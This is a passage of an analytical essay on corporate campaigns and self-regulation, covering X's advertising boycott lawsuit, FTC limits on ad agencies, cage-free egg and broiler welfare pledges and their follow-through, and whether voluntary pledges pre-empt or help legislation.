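Through the suit, Musk was practising private politics himself, using the threat of litigation to press companies to advertise on X. It may have won back some advertisers. TechSpot reports that some felt pressed to resume spending on X to avoid being sued, and that Musk's ties to Donald Trump added to their worry. X dropped Unilever from the case in October 2024. Unilever said that X had "committed to meeting our responsibility standards", according to The Star's *Musk’s X reaches deal to drop Twitch from lawsuit over ad spending* (2025).

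On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* explains her two main reasons. X had not alleged that the advertisers were trying to help a competitor take over the market, or that they tried to stop anyone else from advertising on X. In her words, they "merely decided that they would not buy from X for their own advertising needs". Even if they had decided this together, X's complaint did not describe a violation of competition law. She dismissed the claims against some foreign defendants only because her court lacked jurisdiction over them, so X could bring those claims again elsewhere.

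GARM did not reopen, even though its side had won in court. X appealed, and on 29 July 2026 the WFA (2026) settled, promising not to restart GARM "or a similar initiative". The trade association evidently gave more weight to the amount it had already spent and the prospect of more years in court than to the ruling.

X is still pursuing ten advertisers in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, and in August 2026 the US Department of Justice sided with it, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The dispute is partly about "antitrust injury", the rule that a company can sue only over the kind of loss that competition law exists to prevent. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that when buyers bargain jointly, they harm the seller directly, whether or not any of its rivals are involved.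 The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, agrees that X has alleged the right kind of injury. X could still lose the case over whether the boycott harmed competition. The institute takes no position on that question, which it says the judge confused with antitrust injury.

The advertisers reply that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. The advertisers are in a weaker legal position than ordinary protesters. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a peaceful political boycott by customers, in a case about Black residents of Mississippi who had refused to buy from white merchants. In 1990 the Court denied that protection to lawyers who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until their fees went up. Neither decision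 settles the case of companies that stop advertising over hate speech, because they are businesses acting in a market but are not asking for better prices.

### The Federal Trade Commission's conditions

The US government has meanwhile acted against the agencies that buy space for advertisers. Omnicom and Interpublic, the third- and fourth-largest in the United States, needed approval from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for a $13.5 billion merger. The FTC (2025) approved the merger in September 2025 on condition that Omnicom not refuse to advertise with a publisher because of the publisher's political or ideological views, unless an individual client expressly asks it to. The final order also imposed a compliance monitor. According to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*, the final order appears to go further than the draft, since it covers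 a publisher's views on "the veracity of news reporting".

In April 2026, within weeks of Judge Boyle's ruling, the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding through GARM and an American trade body to set common brand safety standards. Unlike X, the FTC argues that agencies should compete for clients by offering different standards, so an agreement on one standard harms the advertisers who hire them. The three agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, as did Havas soon afterwards on similar terms, and the court approved the orders. All six of the largest agencies are now under such restrictions, although no court has ruled on the accusations after a trial.

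A single company can still tell its agency to keep its advertisements off X or any other platform, but agencies can no longer agree on a common list of what to avoid. A large brand with its own marketing lawyers will manage without a common list, but a smaller company may never give its agency the instruction. Campaigners who want a mass withdrawal will have to persuade advertisers one at a time, and each advertiser will have to be able to show that it decided alone.

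## Getting companies to keep their promises: cage-free eggs and broiler chickens

Animal welfare groups have spent years persuading companies one at a time. From 2015 to 2017, they got more than 300 American food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, mostly by 2025, according to Bollard's *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?* (2019). Bollard, who handles farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, a funder of such campaigns, counts fewer than 50 full-time advocates behind the American pledges and puts the cost to the egg industry at $7 billion to $9.5 billion. Most of the deadlines have passed, so it is now possible to see what companies did once the protests stopped, which also matters to those who propose using the same method for AI.

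A battery cage gives each hen less space than a sheet of paper. In a cage-free barn, hens can walk around and spread their wings, though most never go outdoors. Investigators have found cruel conditions in cage-free barns too, so the campaigns were asking for better treatment but could not guarantee that it would be good.

### How a campaign works

Campaigners begin with a narrow demand and a deadline, such as buying only cage-free eggs by 2025. They first make the demand privately and may offer to help the company find suppliers. If the talks stall, they campaign publicly against that one company, using undercover footage from farms, protests, advertisements and appeals to its business partners. The company can end the campaign by publishing a pledge, and the groups sometimes agree to take down their campaign material in return. They then make the same demand of a competitor, which can no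 longer object that it would be the only one paying more.

Costco faced a campaign like this in 2015, when 26 percent of the eggs it sold were cage-free. By 2019 the figure was 89 percent.

Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a research review for animal advocates, sets out the evidence that campaigns produce pledges. In 2018 Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found that many large companies announced pledges just after a campaign targeted them, some in joint press releases with the campaigners, and that the pledges stopped when campaigns paused. These are case studies without a comparison group, but it is hard to see why hundreds of companies would otherwise have chosen the same reform and the same year.

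Eggs suited the method because going cage-free was cheap. Good Ventures' *Crunch time for cage-free* (2025) estimates that cage-free eggs cost an extra 19 cents a dozen to produce, or about 1.6 cents for the egg in a breakfast sandwich. A hen lays about 300 eggs a year, so keeping her out of a cage costs less than $5 a year. In Egorov and Harstad's model of a boycott, this means c, the company's cost of meeting the demand, is very low.

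The standard was also clear. A farm either has cages or it does not, so a company cannot easily claim to have partly complied. Hundreds of restaurant chains, hotels and food manufacturers bought much the same eggs, so campaigners could reuse their arguments on each of them, and a farm that converted its barns for one buyer could sell to the others.

### Why counting companies can mislead

The Open Wing Alliance, a network of animal groups in 74 countries, tracks the pledges. By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the cage-free egg pledges due by 2024, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025).

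That is an impressive rate, but it gives a small café chain the same weight as a national supermarket. Suppose nine companies that each buy the eggs of 100,000 hens keep their pledges, and a tenth that buys the eggs of 2.1 million hens does not. Then 90 percent of the companies have followed through, but only 30 percent of the hens are out of cages. Betts (2025) announced the figure online, and a reader made this point in reply and suggested weighting each company by the number of hens it affects.

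The weighting matters a great deal in the United States, where supermarkets have been the worst at keeping their pledges. Supermarkets accounted for 81 percent of the eggs that pledges covered, according to a government estimate that Bollard cites.

The rate also fell once the big deadline arrived. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026, companies had fulfilled 93 percent of pledges due by 2024 but only 64 percent of those due by 2025, a figure that includes the older pledges. More than 1,000 pledges fell due in 2025. If about as many had fallen due before then, companies had fulfilled about 35 percent of the 2025 group. Sarfas had written that the earlier record was a good sign for 2025. In hindsight, the companies that chose early dates were probably those that found the change easiest, and they also had extra years to finish late.

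These counts depend on what companies publish. Campaigners usually count a pledge as fulfilled when the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free, though they sometimes check with suppliers or look for an independent audit. A company that has switched without announcing it counts as a failure, so follow-through could be somewhat better than the figures show.

### What changed the American flock

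The share of hens that are cage-free is a better measure of progress than the number of companies that have kept their promises. Bollard writes that 6 percent of the US flock was cage-free in 2014, but that figure apparently leaves out organic hens, which also live without cages. The US Department of Agriculture's weekly *Egg Markets Overview* (2026) includes organic hens.

| Date | Caged hens (millions) | Cage-free hens (millions) | Cage-free share |
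|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 281.6 | 33.2 | 10.5% |
| End of 2018 | 276.1 | 59.9 | 17.8% |
| End of 2021 | 219.4 | 111.1 | 33.6% |
| End of 2024 | 190.7 | 120.2 | 38.7% |
| March 2026 | 169.4 | 146.4 | 46.4% |

On 1 July 2026, USDA (2026) estimated that there were 148.8 million cage-free hens. USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) gives a total of 312 million hens laying eggs for eating, so nearly 48 percent were cage-free. On a consistent count, that share rose by about 37 percentage points in under twelve years, and the cage-free flock grew by about 116 million hens.

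The pledges campaigners won don't explain all of the increase in cage-free hens, because ten states have also passed cage-free laws. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* cites a USDA estimate that bans on selling eggs from caged hens would cover nearly 25 percent of the US population by 2026. If people in those states eat as many eggs as other Americans, supplying them takes about 78 million hens, of which about 8 million would have been cage-free at the 2014 rate. The bans could therefore account directly for up to 70 million of the 116 million extra cage-free hens, or about 60 percent. The real number should be a little lower, since Arizona has delayed its ban by seven years.

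That leaves at least 46 million cage-free hens, about 15 percentage points of the flock, that the bans did not require. Pledges are the most likely reason for most of them. But organic flocks grew by 13 million hens over the same period, and some of that growth probably came from shoppers who would have bought organic eggs even without the pledges.

A study of 44 countries over 13 years, summarised by Faunalytics, provides a rough check. After allowing for legislation, it linked each new pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in a country's cage-free share. At that rate, 300 American pledges would come to about 10 points, which is the same order of magnitude as the 15 points left over. The estimate is crude because a pledge from Walmart covers far more hens than the average pledge in the study.

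The effects of laws and pledges are hard to separate. A company in a state with a ban might have kept its pledge without one, so the ban may get credit for a change that was coming anyway. Pledges can also get credit for changes that laws required. Good Ventures notes that the slowest chains, including Walmart and Kroger, sell at least 25 percent cage-free eggs, but thinks this may be mainly because some states require it. Much of the rise came before the bans in California and Massachusetts were due to take full effect in 2022, but the bans may still have contributed to it, because farmers had to build the barns in advance.

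Bird flu contributed much less to the rise in the cage-free share. The egg industry lost 151.2 million hens to the disease between February 2022 and April 2026, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026). When most of the hens lost are caged, as 85 percent were in early 2026, the cage-free share rises even if no farm changes its practice. But farmers replace their flocks, and at other times the disease has hit cage-free farms harder. The whole flock was about 15 million hens smaller in March 2026 than at the end of 2021. Even if all the missing hens had been caged, restoring them would lower the cage-free share only from 46.4 to 44.3 percent. Bird flu also cannot explain why the number of cage-free hens more than quadrupled.

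### Why supermarkets fell behind

A food manufacturer or restaurant can hide a rise of 1.6 cents per egg in the price of a cake or a breakfast. Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey's all say they now use only cage-free eggs, according to The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026). Supermarkets sell cage-free eggs next to cheaper ones, so shoppers can see the difference in price.

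For supermarkets, the 19 cents is only part of the cost. In 2025 Good Ventures found that a Target in Chicago charged $4.69 for its cheapest dozen cage-free eggs and $2.99 for its cheapest caged ones. In neighbouring Michigan, where the law bans caged eggs, Target sold a cage-free dozen for $2.99. Shops seem to use cage-free eggs to charge more to customers who care how hens are kept, and caged eggs to attract everyone else. A supermarket that keeps its promise would have to give up much of that premium.

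A chain that drops caged eggs might also lose customers to rivals that still sell them. In one American study that Faunalytics describes, 55 percent of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs. A state ban removes this risk because it applies to every shop. Chains that call the change impractical manage it in the states that require it.

A grocery chain that breaks a cage-free pledge may reasonably expect most of its customers never to find out. In one survey, 56 percent of people who buy eggs did not know whether their shop had made such a pledge. Some customers who did find out might leave. In a survey of one large chain's customers, 46 percent said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke a cage-free pledge.

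### Missed deadlines

Walmart was the first big American chain to back away from its promise, blaming its customers and suppliers for not keeping pace. Kroger and Target followed. Albertsons and Marriott kept reporting their progress but quietly removed the promise to reach 100 percent, according to Good Ventures. The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs*, a campaign page from 2026, accuses six more companies, including Unilever, Aldi Süd and Wyndham Hotels, of abandoning their promises, and says some deleted the deadlines from their websites.

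Other companies have kept the promise only where campaigners are strongest. Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release about a protest in Bangkok, compares companies' own reports for different regions. Unilever reports 100 percent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7 percent, and it has said it will end its worldwide commitment. Kraft Heinz's new policy covers only North America and Europe. Sodexo has set deadlines as late as 2035 in countries where cage-free eggs are still hard to buy. Short supply is a better excuse in Asia than in the United States, though Hilton and other companies have made progress in Asia.

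Chick-fil-A, the American chicken chain, promised in 2016 to use only cage-free eggs by 2026. The Takeout's *Chick-Fil-A Swore To Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* quotes the company's statement that meeting the date is now "uncertain due to numerous industry dynamics" and bird flu. The company says it will serve cage-free eggs where the law requires them, but it has not set a new date for switching elsewhere. McDonald's finished its switch in 2023, two years early and during the same outbreak. Good Ventures adds that Chick-fil-A had made little progress before bird flu arrived, so the outbreak looks more like an excuse for the delay than its cause. Supply does not seem to have been the obstacle either. In a trade survey in early 2025, 49 percent of large American egg producers expected no shortage of cage-free eggs that year or next, and nearly all the rest expected only brief ones.

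Unlike the unions that signed the Bangladesh Accord, campaigners have no contract to enforce, so when a company breaks a promise they can only campaign again. The Humane League did this after Marriott and Hilton fell short of early pledges, and by 2019 it had won broader promises with tighter deadlines from both. Marriott has since softened its promise a second time, which suggests that campaigners may have to repeat this work often.

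The largest recent effort was against Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch owner of Food Lion, Stop & Shop, Giant and Hannaford. It had promised to sell only cage-free eggs by the end of 2025, but late in 2024 it moved the date to 2032. Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026) reports that for about a year afterward, animal groups protested at the company's headquarters near Amsterdam and ran Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where it has many shops. In March 2026 the company agreed to set targets every two years, report its progress annually and put up signs pointing shoppers to the cage-free cartons.

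The campaign accepted a deadline seven years later than the one originally promised. Josh Balk, whose group the Accountability Board helped lead the campaign, negotiated the deal and still calls the result the strongest policy of any conventional grocery store in the country. The Vox reporter discloses having once worked at the same organisation as Balk. But the new terms do fix a weakness in the old pledge. When a promise has only one distant date, campaigners can't test it until it is too late for the company to keep it. If the company misses a two-year target, they have a reason to return while it can still catch up.

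Vox reports that activists saw Ahold Delhaize as a test of whether this kind of pressure still works. Kroger, a larger chain, has since become a target too, with Animal Equality asking supporters to press it over its missed deadline (Cervini, *Kroger sells eggs from extreme confinement*, 2026).

### The Better Chicken Commitment

Having won so many egg pledges, the same groups turned to broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat. The Better Chicken Commitment, which they launched in the United States in 2016, asks a company to do five things by a set date, usually 2024 or 2026:

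- give the birds more space;
- provide better conditions in the barn, such as natural light and things to peck at;
- use a less painful method of slaughter;
- switch to breeds that grow more slowly;
- have an outside body check all of this.

Breed is the hardest requirement to meet. Breeders have selected modern broilers to grow so fast that many develop heart disease or can hardly walk. A slower-growing bird suffers less but eats more feed and takes up barn space for longer. Faunalytics estimates that meeting the full commitment raises the cost of producing chicken by 6 to 22 percent.

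As a percentage, that is not far from some estimates for cage-free eggs. But it matters more to companies like KFC and Nando's, which sell chicken as their main product, than eggs do to most companies that made egg pledges, for which they are a minor ingredient. A company's current farms also have to change their breeding stock, and may need more barns, before they can supply slower-growing birds. The US National Restaurant Association objects that these breeds need considerably more land, water and feed and would significantly raise prices for consumers.

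By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 6 percent of the broiler pledges due by 2025, according to Faunalytics. The rate was 35 percent in Europe and 1 percent in North America. Of the companies, 76 percent had published nothing about their progress. American companies had begun to drop out by 2023, when Bloomberg reported a watchdog's finding that 34 brands, including Starbucks and TGI Friday's, had withdrawn their support or stopped reporting.

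The clearest retreat came in Britain, where eight businesses that run 18 restaurant chains, including KFC, Burger King, Nando's and Wagamama, left the commitment together on 19 February 2026 and joined a new industry body, the Sustainable Chicken Forum. According to eFeedLink (2026), the forum objects to the requirement to buy only slower-growing breeds and argues that farming them produces more greenhouse gas. KFC had already dropped its promise on breeds in 2024. Campaigners dispute the forum's environmental claims. They had also offered companies more time, according to an open letter in Public Sector Catering's *NGOs call out companies backtracking better chicken commitments*, so the deadline alone was not the problem.

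The forum resembles the timber industry's rival to the Forest Stewardship Council and fits Baron and Diermeier's model in the same way. Leaving as a group also protects each member, because campaigners can concentrate on only one or two at a time.

The Humane League UK, one of the groups behind the British campaign, says in *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum* that it based its broiler strategy on its success with eggs and overestimated how quickly pledges would lead to change. It now thinks too few people know about fast-growing breeds for a company to lose much by using them. Its survey of 754 people in Britain found that most care about chicken welfare but far fewer consider breed when they shop.

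The same post compares British broiler farming before and after the commitment.

| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% | About 10% |
| Usual stocking density | 38 kg of bird per m² | 30 kg of bird per m² |
| Natural light and enrichment | Very few birds | About 95% of birds |
| Broilers killed per year | About 1 billion | Over 1.2 billion |

Counting only fulfilled pledges misses a good deal of progress. A company that meets every requirement except the one on breed counts as a failure, even though its chickens have about a quarter more room than before. Supermarkets made most of these increases in space, which affect about 900 million birds a year. These figures come from the campaigners and are partly industry estimates. The Humane League UK thinks the changes would have been unlikely without its pressure, but it gives no comparison that would show this.

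The breed requirement can be met. Faunalytics says that the whole Dutch chicken industry now meets a standard higher than the commitment, and attributes this to cooperation along the supply chain. When every farm and shop in a market adopts a standard together, none has to compete with local rivals selling cheaper birds.

### How much a dollar achieves

Donors have paid unusual attention to how much these campaigns achieve for the money. The estimates all rest on some version of this calculation:

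chicken-years per dollar = birds covered × chance of follow-through × years gained ÷ dollars spent

A chicken-year is one year of one bird's life under the better conditions. "Years gained" means how much sooner the change comes because of the campaign. Suppose a $1 million campaign wins a pledge covering 500,000 hens, the company has a 60 percent chance of keeping it, and the campaign brings the change forward by ten years. Each dollar then buys 3 chicken-years. If the chance is 30 percent and the change comes only five years sooner, each dollar buys 0.75. Nobody can observe the years gained, and how often companies keep their pledges is only now becoming clear.

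The best-known estimate, Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, covers all the egg and broiler pledges that charities won worldwide from 2005 to 2018. The range is the author's subjective 90 percent confidence interval and excludes indirect effects, such as making later laws easier to pass.

Its author, Saulius Šimčikas, later produced a more detailed estimate, which includes campaigns for laws, but he could not publish it. In a comment on *Prioritising animal welfare over global health*, he gives the result as 65 chicken-years per dollar for 2019 and 2020, and about two and a half times as much for 2016 to 2018. The fall is consistent with campaigners winning over the most willing companies first. Another commenter argues that an extra dollar today achieves far less than the average dollar did before 2018, so past averages are a poor guide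 for new donors.

Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates charities, estimated that The Humane League's work on holding British companies to their broiler pledges helps 46 chickens per dollar. That number is not comparable with the others, because a broiler lives for only a few weeks. The evaluators called their figures for how much the work speeds up change "extremely rough estimates based on the limited evidence available." As The Humane League UK points out, the evaluators had already allowed for delays and broken promises, but eight businesses leaving at once is a reason to think the allowance was too small.

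*Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken* finds 10.8 chicken-years per dollar for hens and 3.0 for broilers. It also guesses how much each bird gains, on a scale where 1 is a year of life in full health and negative numbers mean a life worse than none. A hen's year scores −1.69 in a conventional cage and −0.333 in a cage-free barn, a gain of about 1.36. A broiler's score rises from −2.27 to −0.161, a gain of about 2.11. Multiplying chicken-years per dollar by these gains gives about 15 units of welfare per dollar for hens and 6 for broilers, so on these assumptions egg campaigns did more good for the money, even though each broiler gains more.

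### Do better conditions entrench animal farming?

Some animal advocates oppose welfare reforms altogether. They argue that shoppers who feel better about eggs will buy more of them, that praise for reformed companies makes animal farming more respectable, and that farmers who borrow to build new barns will want to use them for decades. British chicken consumption did rise during the broiler campaign, though The Humane League UK attributes this to marketing and changing tastes.

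Supporters of reform reply that better conditions raise the price of animal products, which should reduce sales slightly, and that hens alive now cannot wait for farming to end. Some companies have also met their pledges partly by using fewer eggs. Conagra and PepsiCo, among others, have described replacing eggs in their recipes as a step towards becoming cage-free. Producers can also abandon systems they have invested in. British egg producers spent £400 million on larger "enriched" cages and, according to Bollard, were removing them a few years later because buyers no longer wanted the eggs. Good Ventures reports that Wayne Hsiung, an activist who at first opposed the cage-free campaigns, now calls them probably the most successful in the history of animal rights.

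By the welfare scores above, a hen that moves from a cage to a barn gains about 1.36 a year, while an additional hen in a barn adds a loss of 0.333. Entrenchment would therefore make the reform do more harm than good only if farmers kept more than about four extra hens for each one freed from a cage, or if each year of better conditions delayed the end of egg farming by more than about four years. With a price difference of 19 cents a dozen, the first is very unlikely. The second is harder to rule out because nobody knows when egg farming would otherwise end. The scores are also one analyst's guesses about what a hen feels.

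## Whether corporate victories lead to regulation or replace it

While American animal groups were collecting cage-free pledges from food companies, they were also asking states to ban cages. The pledges could have made bans less likely. A company that has promised to change can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary, and voters who hear about the promise may think the problem is solved. Researchers call this effect of self-regulation pre-emption. But a promise can also help a law pass, because it shows legislators that the change is affordable. It can also divide an industry that was united against the law, and companies that have already paid for the change may want their rivals to pay too.

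### Doing just enough to avoid a law

People who want a law have to spend time and money organising for it, and *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) shows how companies can take advantage of that. For example, if a law would be worth £10 million to the public and getting it passed would cost campaigners £4 million, they would campaign for it. But if companies voluntarily make an improvement worth slightly more than £6 million, the law would add less than £4 million, so it would no longer be worth campaigning for and the companies would not have to do more.

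If organising becomes cheaper, companies have to do more. If it cost £2 million, they would need to offer £8 million of improvement. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. When the threat grew, companies released less. This supports the half of the theory that says companies clean up under pressure, but it does not show that the clean-up then prevented a law.

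Pre-emption of this kind need not hurt the public if the companies keep their promises. In the first example, people end up about £6 million better off either way, and pre-emption avoids £4 million in lobbying costs. But if the companies drop half of the improvement after the campaign ends, the public gains only about £3 million and has given up the law.

### Wanting rivals bound too

Lyon and Salant's *Linking Public and Private Politics* (2013) argues, by contrast, that campaigning against one company at a time can help win a law for everyone, even though it looks inefficient, because each company that gives in has less reason to oppose the law.

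Suppose companies A and B sell the same product, which costs each of them £10 a unit to make. The price starts at £100 and falls by £1 for every unit they sell in total. Each company chooses how much to sell given what the other sells. Changing the disputed practice raises the cost to £16 a unit.

| Situation | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | £900 | £900 |
| Only A changes, after a campaign | £676 | £1,024 |
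| A law binds both | £784 | £784 |

Before the campaign, a law would cost each company £116, so both oppose it. After A gives in, a law would raise A's profit by £108, so A should lobby for one. B would now lose £240, about twice as much as before, and will fight harder, even though the industry's total loss from a law has fallen from £232 to £132.

The argument also depends on A being unable to go back. If A can quietly break its promise, it would earn £900 without a law and £784 with one, so it would oppose the law again. A company that has rebuilt its barns or factories is therefore a more reliable ally than one that has only published a pledge.

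Some companies may do more than the law requires to encourage tougher rules that hurt their rivals. But they also have a reason to hesitate, because regulators with discretion may demand more from a company that has shown it can comply. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) cites both ideas.

### A waiting game between company and regulator

Regulators also have to decide whether to act or wait. In the simplest version of Egorov and Harstad's model with a regulator, there is no activist. The company can regulate itself at any time, and the regulator can impose a rule at any time. The model uses these quantities, all counted per year except the discount rate:

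- s is the regulator's benefit once the practice changes, with or without a law.
- q is her cost of regulating.
- c is the company's cost of changing the practice.
- k is the extra cost to the company if a law forces the change, for instance through inspections and paperwork.
- r is the discount rate.

If the company knew that a law was coming next month, it would change this month to avoid k, and a regulator who knew that the company was about to change would wait to avoid q. To avoid being predictable, each acts at a random time, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

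A regulator who waits gives up s − q a year, but the company may act first, which would save her q every year from then on, worth q/r today. Her loss equals her expected gain when the company self-regulates at the rate r(s−q)/q. A company that waits saves c a year but risks a law that would cost it an extra k/r. Its saving equals its expected extra cost when the regulator acts at the rate rc/k.

With r = 0.1, s = 2 and q = c = k = 1, both rates are 0.1 per year. The practice changes after five years on average, and in half of cases the change comes through a law. If the company could not regulate itself, the regulator would have no reason to wait and would act at once.

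| Situation | Company's rate | Regulator's rate | Average delay | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.100 | 0.100 | 5 years | 50% |
| More serious harm (s = 3) | 0.200 | 0.100 | 3.3 years | 33% |
| Costlier for the regulator (q = 1.6) | 0.025 | 0.100 | 8 years | 80% |
| Costlier for the company (k = 4) | 0.100 | 0.025 | 8 years | 20% |

Surprisingly, a law becomes more likely when it costs the regulator more. The regulator would save more if the company acted first, so she is willing to wait even when the company is slow, and the company can take its time. When a law would cost the company a lot, even a small risk of one is enough to make the company consider acting.

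In the starting case, being able to regulate itself cuts the present value of the company's costs from 20 to 10. The regulator gets 10 either way, because she loses as much from the delay as she saves in costs. Activists, who want the harm to stop and do not pay to administer the law, lose a third of what immediate regulation would have been worth to them.

Egorov and Harstad find the reverse when no regulator is active. The possibility of self-regulation then helps activists, because it gives them something to demand, and hurts the company. A boycott makes self-regulation more likely in this setting, but makes a law more likely when a regulator is active. Activism and public regulation are still substitutes in the model, in the sense that campaigners who expect a law anyway have less reason to boycott.

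The model's weakest assumption is that the regulator can act whenever she likes. American campaigners often turned to companies because they expected nothing from legislatures, and the version of the model without a regulator fits that situation better.

### Do pledges change what voters want?

If pledges do pre-empt laws, they probably do so partly through public opinion. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In different versions of the programme, all or only half of the companies in the industry took part, and the promised recycled content varied from 30 to 70 percent.

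Modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, especially when the whole industry joined. In simulations based on the experiments, the side in favour of a law prevailed in 68 percent of cases without self-regulation (Malhotra 2019). That figure fell to 4 percent when every company made a demanding promise and to 16 percent when every company made a weak one. An industry could therefore get most of the political benefit from a promise that changed little, as long as every company made it.

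Figures like these can make a shift in opinion look larger than it is, because a small change in support can reverse the result. In random groups of 101 people, a fall in average support from 52 to 45 percent would cut the chance of a majority from about 66 to 16 percent.

Later tests found much smaller effects. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using real company publicity. Reading about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste did not significantly affect support for bottle deposit laws. It improved people's opinion of the company but did not make them more likely to follow its advice for or against such a law.

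For their second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose an issue on which people were less likely to have fixed views, a type of insecticide that harms bees. Reading about Walmart's efforts to reduce its use raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. It changed two beliefs, whose effects on support nearly cancelled out. Participants thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support, but they also thought someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less.

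Kim and colleagues also repeated the Malhotra study's test of industry-wide action. They found no effect in the full sample, and a fall of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information. This makes a large effect on ordinary voters doubtful. The results provide little evidence about activists and officials, because Kim and colleagues did not test them. The researchers also point out that voluntary action might still give companies more credibility when they lobby regulators directly.

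Other results also point to small or mixed effects. Dana and Nadler found in two studies that news of a company's change could increase support for a law, depending on the person's politics. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022), a survey experiment with 2,112 people, found that attitudes shifted but policy preferences changed only modestly. Changemakr's *Sustainable investors more likely to engage on climate policy* describes a working paper by Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel on a Swiss climate law that went to a popular vote in 2023. Giving people the option to invest in a climate-conscious fund did not weaken their support for the law.

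Pledges can affect voters only if voters know about them. In a survey of American egg buyers, Caputo (2023) found that just 19 percent believed their grocery store had made a cage-free pledge, so few people can have turned against a cage ban because of such a pledge.

### Eggs: pledges first, then laws in some states

The order of events in the United States is at least consistent with pledges helping laws along.

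| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | California voters ban the most restrictive cages, with effect from 2015 |
| 2012 | Congress considers a national move to larger cages, which fails |
| 2015–2017 | More than 300 American food companies pledge to go cage-free |
| 2016 | Massachusetts voters pass a cage-free law |
| 2018 | Rhode Island legislators and California voters pass cage-free laws |
| 2019 | Washington, Oregon and Michigan follow |
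| 2020–2022 | Colorado, Nevada, Utah and Arizona follow |

All ten state cage-free laws came after the wave of corporate pledges began. But the pledges covered the whole country, and 40 states still have no such law. Nine of the ten states that do (all except Rhode Island) let citizens put a proposed law to a popular vote, so the threat of a ballot seems to explain where laws passed better than the pledges do. A ballot also suits this issue because someone who buys the cheapest eggs may still vote for a ban that applies to every shop.

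Some producers supported or accepted these laws. Michigan's egg industry supported the 2019 law, which required cage-free housing but gave farms until the end of 2024, about five years longer than the state's earlier rules. Colorado's producers accepted a law in 2020 partly to avoid a ballot measure. A farm that was already building cage-free barns for customers with pledges had less reason to oppose a ban on cages, much as Lyon and Salant would predict. But the ballot threat gave producers a reason to negotiate even without those pledges.

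A weak law can also get in the way of a stronger private standard, as the failed bill of 2012 would have. The egg industry's main trade group wanted one national standard, and the Humane Society of the United States agreed to back larger "enriched" cages because it saw no prospect of getting rid of cages altogether. According to Good Ventures, the pork industry blocked the bill because it feared any federal law on farm animals. This looked like a defeat for the animal groups at the time, but if the bill had passed, farms would have spent heavily on new cages, and campaigners would have found it much harder to ask for cage-free eggs three years later.

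Opponents have since tried to delay or override the state laws. Nevada's governor suspended the state's ban for 120 days in 2025, while egg prices were high, and Arizona delayed its own until 2034. The Supreme Court upheld California's law against a challenge by pork producers in 2023. But the US Department of Justice sued the state in July 2025, arguing that federal law on egg inspection overrides its rules, and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins has pressed Congress to void every state ban on selling caged eggs.

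Europe has had similar trouble turning corporate progress into law. By 2025, 62 percent of European hens were cage-free, yet the European Commission had missed its own 2023 deadline for proposing a ban on cages.

### Forest pledges and the EU deforestation law

The failure of corporate pledges on deforestation became an argument for a law. In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, whose members include many of the world's largest food manufacturers and retailers, promised to help end net deforestation by 2020, but the companies missed the target. In 2023 the European Union adopted a law on imports of cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood. Companies must show that these goods, and many products made from them, do not come from land deforested after 31 December 2020, and must give the location of each plot where they were produced.

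The pledges had also made such a law more practical. Traders and environmental groups had spent years learning to match satellite images to farms, and the European rule relies on much the same method. The rule covers only goods sold in or exported from the EU, so traders can still sell soy from newly cleared land to buyers elsewhere.

The law was due to apply from 30 December 2024. Brazil, Indonesia, the United States and many companies asked for more time, and the EU postponed it by a year. In December 2025 the EU postponed it again, to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and to 30 June 2027 for most small ones. It also simplified the paperwork and ordered a further review. As of early December 2026, three and a half years after the law entered into force, importers still do not have to comply.

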